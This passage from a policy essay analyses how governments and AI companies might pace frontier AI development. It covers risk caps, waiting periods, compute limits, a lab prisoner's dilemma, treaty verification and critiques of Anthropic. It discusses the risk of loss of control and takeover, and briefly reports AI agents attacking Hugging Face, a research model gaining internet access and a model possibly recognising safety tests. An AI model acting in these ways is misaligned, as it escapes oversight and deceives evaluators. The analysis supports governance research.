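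The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. The government caps the risk from the three leading companies at about 5% a month in total, and it allows no milestone to arrive more than 12 months late. That leaves 30 months. The two promises then conflict as follows:

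1. Without any safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. On average, people would lose control of it within about 11 days.
2. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times (2^5.8 is roughly 57).
3. Even if companies devoted all their computing power to safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months. On unrounded figures, the whole job takes at least 17.2 months.
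4. If research is only a times as productive as the scenario assumes, the job takes 17.2/a months. It fits into 30 months only if a is at least 0.57.

If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule would let the government keep both promises, and it would have to accept more danger or more delay. Even above 57%, it might not keep both, because companies also need computing power for development.

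Gan describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. Companies spend the first year entirely on safety research, then develop AI at the original pace, one year late. Their total computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. At 69% productivity, this plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If productivity is between 57% and 69%, the model does not determine whether any plan would work.

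The monthly cap protects less than it may seem to. A company group that stayed exactly at the cap for 30 months would run a 77% risk of catastrophe. The plan's total risk is much lower because its monthly risk stays far below the cap for most of that time.

These figures all depend on the judgements of one group, the AI Futures Project, which supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk and the 12-month limit. Nobody has measured how effectively safety research prevents catastrophe, so Gan infers it from the group's guess that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk to 40%, treating that regime as a 12-month pause. Many experts think the risk is much smaller, and the median estimate in surveys of AI researchers is 5–10%. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the cap stayed the same, the final model would need only about two halvings, which would take about six months. The method is more useful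 than the numbers because it shows what a government would have to know before making both promises.

### When should the pause begin?

Gan's model also tests the advice to pause late. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results still apply to later models, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the beginning, which reduces the risk from 75% to 15%. If stronger models make research three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless, the best time moves to about nine months in. Even then, pausing late instead of immediately only lowers the risk from 30% to 27%.

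A pause can also come too late. In the main scenario, pausing after about month 16 increases the risk if safety research continues at its usual level. By then the existing model is very dangerous to operate, and further development adds little danger that a pause could prevent. Bostrom's late pause is therefore much safer if developers keep the finished system contained and run it only for safety research.

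If safety research achieved nothing, slowing development could increase the risk, because people would spend longer with each dangerous model. In the main scenario, limiting computing power for development would then raise the risk by about five percentage points.

### Would a richer world be safer?

Economists have asked the broader question of how fast an economy should grow if new technology could destroy it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes two models, by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which inventors can work on either ordinary or safety technology. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, but survival remains just as valuable. A rich enough society therefore shifts its effort towards safety, even if that slows growth.

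This can be an argument for growing faster now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that if a dangerous technology already exists, stopping growth is not safe. Growth brings protective technology sooner and makes people wealthier, and so more willing to pay for it. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

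An earlier version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration itself adds to the danger. Both could apply to AI. If AI takes only 18 months to go from automating programming to outperforming every expert, governments will have little time to turn new wealth into protection, and developers will have little time to learn from one model before building the next. So the argument supports growth in general better than it supports a race to superintelligence.

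Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study transformative AI directly and reach a more cautious conclusion. They find that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If the risk could not be brought down to zero, the planner might decide not to build the technology at all. The result reverses only if greater wealth can keep improving people's lives without limit.

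Bostrom tolerates far more risk partly because he expects AI to lengthen people's lives as well as make them richer. A person who already has plenty gains little from becoming ten times richer, but may gain a lot from living ten times as long. In a 2024 model, Jones similarly found that people should accept much more risk from AI if it also reduces mortality. The case for hurrying therefore depends much more on medical breakthroughs than on economic growth.

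### How productive is safety research?

People disagree about whose lives to count and how much to value a longer life, but how long to wait depends even more on how quickly research reduces the risk. McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year, starting from a 50% risk, is a rate of about 0.02. In Gan's scenario, research at its usual level removes 8.3% of the remaining danger each month, a yearly rate of about 1.03. The second is some 50 times as fast. Putting both rates into the simple rule, with a 50% risk today, gives:

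| Rate at which research reduces risk | Counting only deaths among people alive today | Counting only extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a year | Launch at once | Wait about 118 years |
| 1.03 a year | Wait about 3 years | Wait about 6 years |

If research is as productive as in the second row, people with very different values could agree on a delay of three to six years. If it is as slow as in the first row, compromise is harder, because one side would launch immediately and the other would wait more than a century.

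Amodei asks for an extra year or two and Lifland for many years, partly because they make different guesses about how fast the risk of catastrophe falls. The evidence so far does not settle whose guess is closer. Anthropic cut one kind of bad behaviour about twelvefold in five months, and if the risk of catastrophe had fallen in proportion, that would be extremely fast. But the behaviour was a known fault in a model that people could still correct, and some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests.

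Because the rate is unknown, fixing the length of a delay in advance makes little sense. A government could begin with a short delay, measure how much safer it has made the next model, and decide whether to extend it. Better measurements could also reduce how much service customers lose. In Gan's scenario, a government that can rule out only productivity below 69% of the assumed level needs a plan that deprives customers of 13% of five years' services. If it could rule out anything below 100%, seven and a half months of safety research at the start would be enough, and the loss would fall to about 4%.

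## Can the order be kept while companies and countries compete?

A developer that delays its models to make them safer gives rivals time to overtake it. If every developer faces this pressure, they may all hurry even though each would prefer that everyone waited.

### Why rivals may race against their own wishes

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to wait for better safeguards or race ahead. The table gives made-up scores for how good each outcome is for each of them:

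| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 4 |
| A races | A: 4, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

If B waits, A scores 3 by waiting and 4 by racing. If B races, A scores 0 by waiting and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and score 1, although they could both have scored 3 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

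A developer in this position has two motives for racing, the fear of losing and the hope of winning. If it thought a rushed AI would be dangerous even for the winner, it might score racing alone as a 2 instead of a 4. It would then wait as long as it knew its rival was waiting, so inspections that proved this might be enough to prevent a race. Inspections alone would not stop a developer that still scored racing alone as a 4, because it would gain most by racing while its rival waited.

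Such a developer has to expect a penalty. With these scores the average penalty must be more than 1 point, so if inspectors catch only half of all violations, each one they catch must cost more than 2. The rival can also supply the penalty by retaliating. Suppose the developers choose again every month, a cheat goes unnoticed for k months, and after that both race. Cheating gains 1 point a month until the rival notices and costs 2 points a month from then on, so waiting is at least as good if

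δᵏ ≥ 1/3

Here δ is the chance that the contest continues for another month without anyone winning for good. The rival can take up to 10 months to notice if δ is 90%, but only 3 months if it is 70%. Inspectors therefore need to work faster as developers get closer to a decisive advantage.

A large lead helps in another way, because a developer that is far ahead can wait a few months and still be first. If it waits while its rival races, it might score 2 instead of 0. It then has less fear of losing, but it may still be tempted to race to win outright. A legal limit that applies to everyone, with a big enough penalty, deals with both the fear and the temptation.

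### The calls for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The statement says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Pacing means slowing capability gains without stopping them.

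The AI workers who signed wanted to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party to confirm that everyone was doing it, but were not asking for a pause now, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms for this before the government got involved.

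In September, Amodei went further and said that companies had to slow down now. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
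3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI matched it. The second step faces a legal obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety.

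OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day, and so did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has also backed pacing, as IFP notes. Altman said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, even though Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement. If the others mean what they say, they are mostly afraid of losing, and verification could help a lot. But if a voluntary agreement didn't include Meta, each of the others would have a reason to leave.

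President Trump rejected the idea two days after Amodei's essay. He told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", and that although guardrails were possible, "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. His adviser David Sacks told the companies that, since they were the frontier, they should slow down if they wanted to and stop pretending that they needed permission. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that House Speaker Mike Johnson also said safety was the companies' responsibility. Saunders adds that members of Congress had already written the kind of antitrust bill the companies wanted, but the AI bill due for a vote that week was a different one.

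Sacks was right that a company can slow down a little without permission. OpenAI did so a week later. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its leading models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. At the recent average rate of progress, models gain less than half a point on Epoch AI's index in 11 days, and in November OpenAI's best public model was still roughly level with Anthropic's. A company can evidently pause for this long without falling far behind. A year-long pause would be different, and Sacks's reply does not address why companies want an agreement for one.

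At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law:

- companies assess the risks whenever they start to train or internally use a new leading model;
- government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models;
- every leading company admits embedded evaluators;
- a speed limit prevents AI from building its successors without human involvement;
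- the government can block a model that crosses a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks called the new plan "regulatory capture". Terry (2026) found in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic.

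### Waiting periods and age limits

Under Amodei's speed limit, a company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

The cost of the rule depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the help that the newest model gives to researchers doubles every d months. If they can use only models that are at least w months old, they get this share of the help:

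2^(−w/d)

With a three-month wait, researchers keep 84% of the help if it doubles every year, 59% if it doubles every four months, and 13% if it doubles every month. The rule therefore takes away more of the help as progress speeds up, and it takes away the most during an explosive acceleration, when people most need the time.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a longer limit of about nine months. At a four-month doubling time, researchers would keep only 21% of the newest model's help. The group points out that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to object, because they should expect the rule to slow progress only slightly. The public would also probably get each model before its developer used it for research, which would give governments and outside researchers a chance to notice problems. But auditors would have to judge which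 uses of a model count as AI research.

### Limits on computing power

A government could instead limit the computing power that companies use for research. Under one version of the AI Futures Project's plan, a company would have to devote at least 70% of its computing power to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause.

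Companies could try to pass off capability research as safety research. To prevent this, the group would require them to publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and give the benefit to its competitors. The group still expects some safety work to improve capabilities, and counts this as another 5% in its calculations.

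A limit of this kind weakens over time. Suppose a company had used half its computing power to make models more capable, and the rule cut that share to a tenth. If the company's total computing power tripled every year, it would be using as much for this work as before in about a year and a half. The AI Futures Project also expects most of the extra time to come while AI is at fairly low levels of capability, although time is more valuable later, when the risks are higher and AI can help more with safety.

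Slower growth in computing power would have a more lasting effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. A horizon that now doubles every four months would then double every eight. The model assumes that better software alone cannot start a runaway acceleration, so it leaves out the scenario that worries the AI Futures Project most.

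*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on total research computing and a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap. The cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax is for harms that grow gradually. It also proposes a separate tax on the use of very capable AI to slow mass unemployment, which makes it one of the few pacing plans that would directly give more time to prepare safety nets.

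### Risk caps and if-then rules

Speed is only a rough guide to danger, so the AI Futures Project also considered limiting the danger itself. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would each estimate the chance that a company causes an irreversible AI takeover in the coming period. The government would average their estimates and require the company to stay below a cap, such as 1% a month. A company could do this by using slower but safer methods, or by withdrawing a misaligned model, without slowing everything down. Li Gan has modelled a cap of this kind.

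A ceiling of 1% a month is very high. American aviation rules allow about a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and 1% a month works out to about 14,000 times that hourly risk. Even so, the assessors would struggle to show that a company was under the ceiling, because they would be estimating the chance of an event that has never happened. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could press for high ones to punish a company it disliked. In the summer, the AI Futures Project called risk caps its best guess at the ideal system, but by December it thought limits on research computing were the better way to start.

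IFP's scheme doesn't set a fixed speed for AI progress. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. It would give a company incentives to move people and computing power away from that research only if the company crossed a threshold. IFP wants any early measure to be worthwhile even if the danger never appears, and to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. It accepts that AI might still progress much faster than it does today. This makes the scheme easier to support, but it also means that someone who wants years of extra time might get none.

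### Two plans for an international agreement

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The ban would be strict, since DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

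The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it necessary, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. Eventually home computers might be powerful enough to do it, and governments could not monitor those without intruding on everyone.

*AI 2040: Plan A* by the AI Futures Project describes a slower joint advance. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, just in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, so each country can see what the others are doing and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each side can also destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapses, so that the chips built up in the meantime don't fuel a sudden race. The group recommends this plan but does not predict it. According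 to the Japanese website Timewell, its authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening and a full-speed race 25–50%.

### How much time would each measure buy?

In his reply to Amodei's November essay, Lifland estimates what some of these measures would achieve. His figures are medians from the AI Futures Project's model, and he stresses that they are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay until AI research is fully automated | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
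|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The first estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, however small. A rule that applies only to significantly better models, as Amodei proposes, would probably achieve less.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed the start of a large training run by six weeks. Lifland thinks this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects his estimate is slightly low. The company continues its research during the delay, so it can start the run with better methods. Delaying one step of development therefore postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the delay.

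Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on alignment. Lifland estimates that his waiting period would provide at most five months of that, unless the agency extended it. It could still be useful, because Anthropic needed about five months to correct the worst faults of Mythos 5.

### Would China overtake the United States?

How long American companies can wait without falling behind depends on their lead over Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project put the lead at four to eight months in the summer of 2026. It thought China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods, and these would stop improving. Scher and colleagues had estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months.

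China's main weakness is computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This comparison covers only two sites, so it does not show how far behind China is overall. But Huawei also makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

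American export controls are partly responsible. On 19 November the United States closed a gap by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are. According to unnamed sources cited by the Business Times, the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to chips in such data centres. Amodei supports three further chip bills, and says that the United States can use such controls to slow China down while taking reasonable precautions at home.

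Chip controls also encourage Chinese developers to build more efficient models. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how they have concentrated on such models because they cannot match American computing power. More efficient methods would help them narrow the gap and make any limit based on computing power harder to enforce. Stricter controls could also make China less willing to sign an agreement, though they would give it a reason to bargain.

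The lead is also worth little if China can copy American models. The AI Futures Project does not think American companies could keep out a determined state, so if they race to build a very capable model, Chinese spies might steal it soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

On these estimates, the China objection fails against a short delay. A waiting period that sets companies back two to five months would use up much of a four-to-eight-month lead, but probably not all of it, and the government could suspend the rule if a Chinese company caught up. The objection is much stronger against a delay of several years, and even Amodei's year or two is longer than the present lead. A delay that long would work only if chip controls slowed China considerably or China agreed to wait.

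Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing the race. The United States would risk losing part of its lead before it knew whether China would agree.

The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI. Amodei wrote in November that the White House, which hosted a Chinese state visit in September, took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. IFP wants American officials to use the countries' existing dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance. Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that China has been pursuing its own rules for AI, but she thinks global cooperation is unlikely before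 a major incident. A hotline could help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after an accident, but it would not limit AI training.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to starting with democracies at all. It argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, a body with wider legitimacy should have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems, and it proposes a United Nations process. A UN process might make the rules more acceptable to countries outside the coalition, but negotiations among nearly 200 countries could easily take longer than the year or so that the United States can safely wait.

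### Could someone cheat?

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's site argued that China could gain by signing Plan A and secretly continuing its research, because the deal would slow the United States whatever happened to the secret project. This is the case in the payoff table where China races while the United States waits.

Large training runs are hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips uses about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and its builders have to buy the chips from one of very few suppliers. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies follow chip sales and electricity use, protect whistleblowers and demand inspections. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the leading models, so agencies could also keep track of most of them.

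A smaller project might still escape notice, but it would need years to catch up with a paused leader, according to an estimate Carlsmith cites. A large project would catch up sooner, so inspectors would have much less time to find it. Their job will be harder if they start late, since large secret facilities probably do not exist yet but could soon, according to Scher and colleagues.

Checking that a known data centre is not training new models is a more immediate problem. Inspectors can do this today only with regular physical access, which would also expose commercial and military secrets. IFP therefore proposes a joint government and industry group to develop verification technology, with test equipment, prizes and one data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. This technology is itself a safeguard, and it has to be ready before any agreement that relies on it.

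Carlsmith is more hopeful about rules within one country than about international ones. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he also warns against ruling out an extraordinary effort, because political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world and because the narrow chip supply chain gives governments a lot of leverage.

### Who would control the rules?

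Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei's plan would help Anthropic most. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for a slowdown. The plan would require competitors to adopt practices that Anthropic already has, and Anthropic could drop any part of it that became inconvenient.

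Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors have power because the government sends them. If an evaluator has the same skills as the Anthropic employees at the next desk but earns a fifth as much, Karpf expects the evaluator to apply for a job at Anthropic. If Anthropic's backers pay the evaluators as much as Anthropic pays its own staff, the evaluators have a reason to please the company. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

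Karpf and Sacks both fear that the companies will write their own rules. Sacks still prefers to leave safety to the companies, which would give them even more control, while Karpf wants the government to enforce rules that the industry has not designed. Karpf's objection therefore supports keeping evaluators but having public officials appoint and pay them, and banning them from taking jobs at the companies for some years.

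Amodei's November essay answers some of this criticism. He wants the law to require evaluators. He also thinks a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, a view Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and that compliance should not protect a careless company from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to shield itself would have asked for the opposite on the last two points.

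A slowdown could also give governments too much power. The commenter who worried about Chinese cheating thought Plan A would mean that the American and Chinese governments constantly monitor all computing. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but consider the present course more dangerous. They expect that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence with little oversight, between one and ten people might control it. The AI Futures Project has the same fear, so its plan makes research public and lets many companies catch up.

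A risk cap would be easier to abuse than a limit on computing power. The limit is the same for every company, so an official who wanted to favour one would have to ignore a visible violation. A risk cap depends on judgement, so a biased official could disguise favouritism as a judgement about risk. Governments would also need legal authority for either kind of rule. The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could start pacing with hardly any preparation, but a commenter on its post replied that no existing statute mentions limits on computing power or capability. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power would fill part of this gap, but only for imminent catastrophic risks.

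### Does it help to have careful companies in front?

Anthropic competes because it believes a careful company at the front can improve the whole industry. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If Anthropic slowed down alone and fell behind, it would lose some of this influence.

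But a leading company also makes its rivals hurry, as Amodei admits. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, so spreading them isn't worth speeding everyone up. He also notes that Amodei concedes the method works to some extent for a company in second place. The prisoner's dilemma can explain why Anthropic does not stop while others race, but it is a much weaker defence of trying to lead.

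On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, including Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

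The steps Anthropic announced at the end of the month only partly answer the charge. By Lifland's estimates, they would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks, which is useful practice but a small sacrifice. Each company could give better evidence of its motives by stating how long it would stop training more capable models if inspectors confirmed that the others had stopped too. A company that races only because it fears losing would give up little by making that promise, while one that hopes to win would have a reason to refuse.
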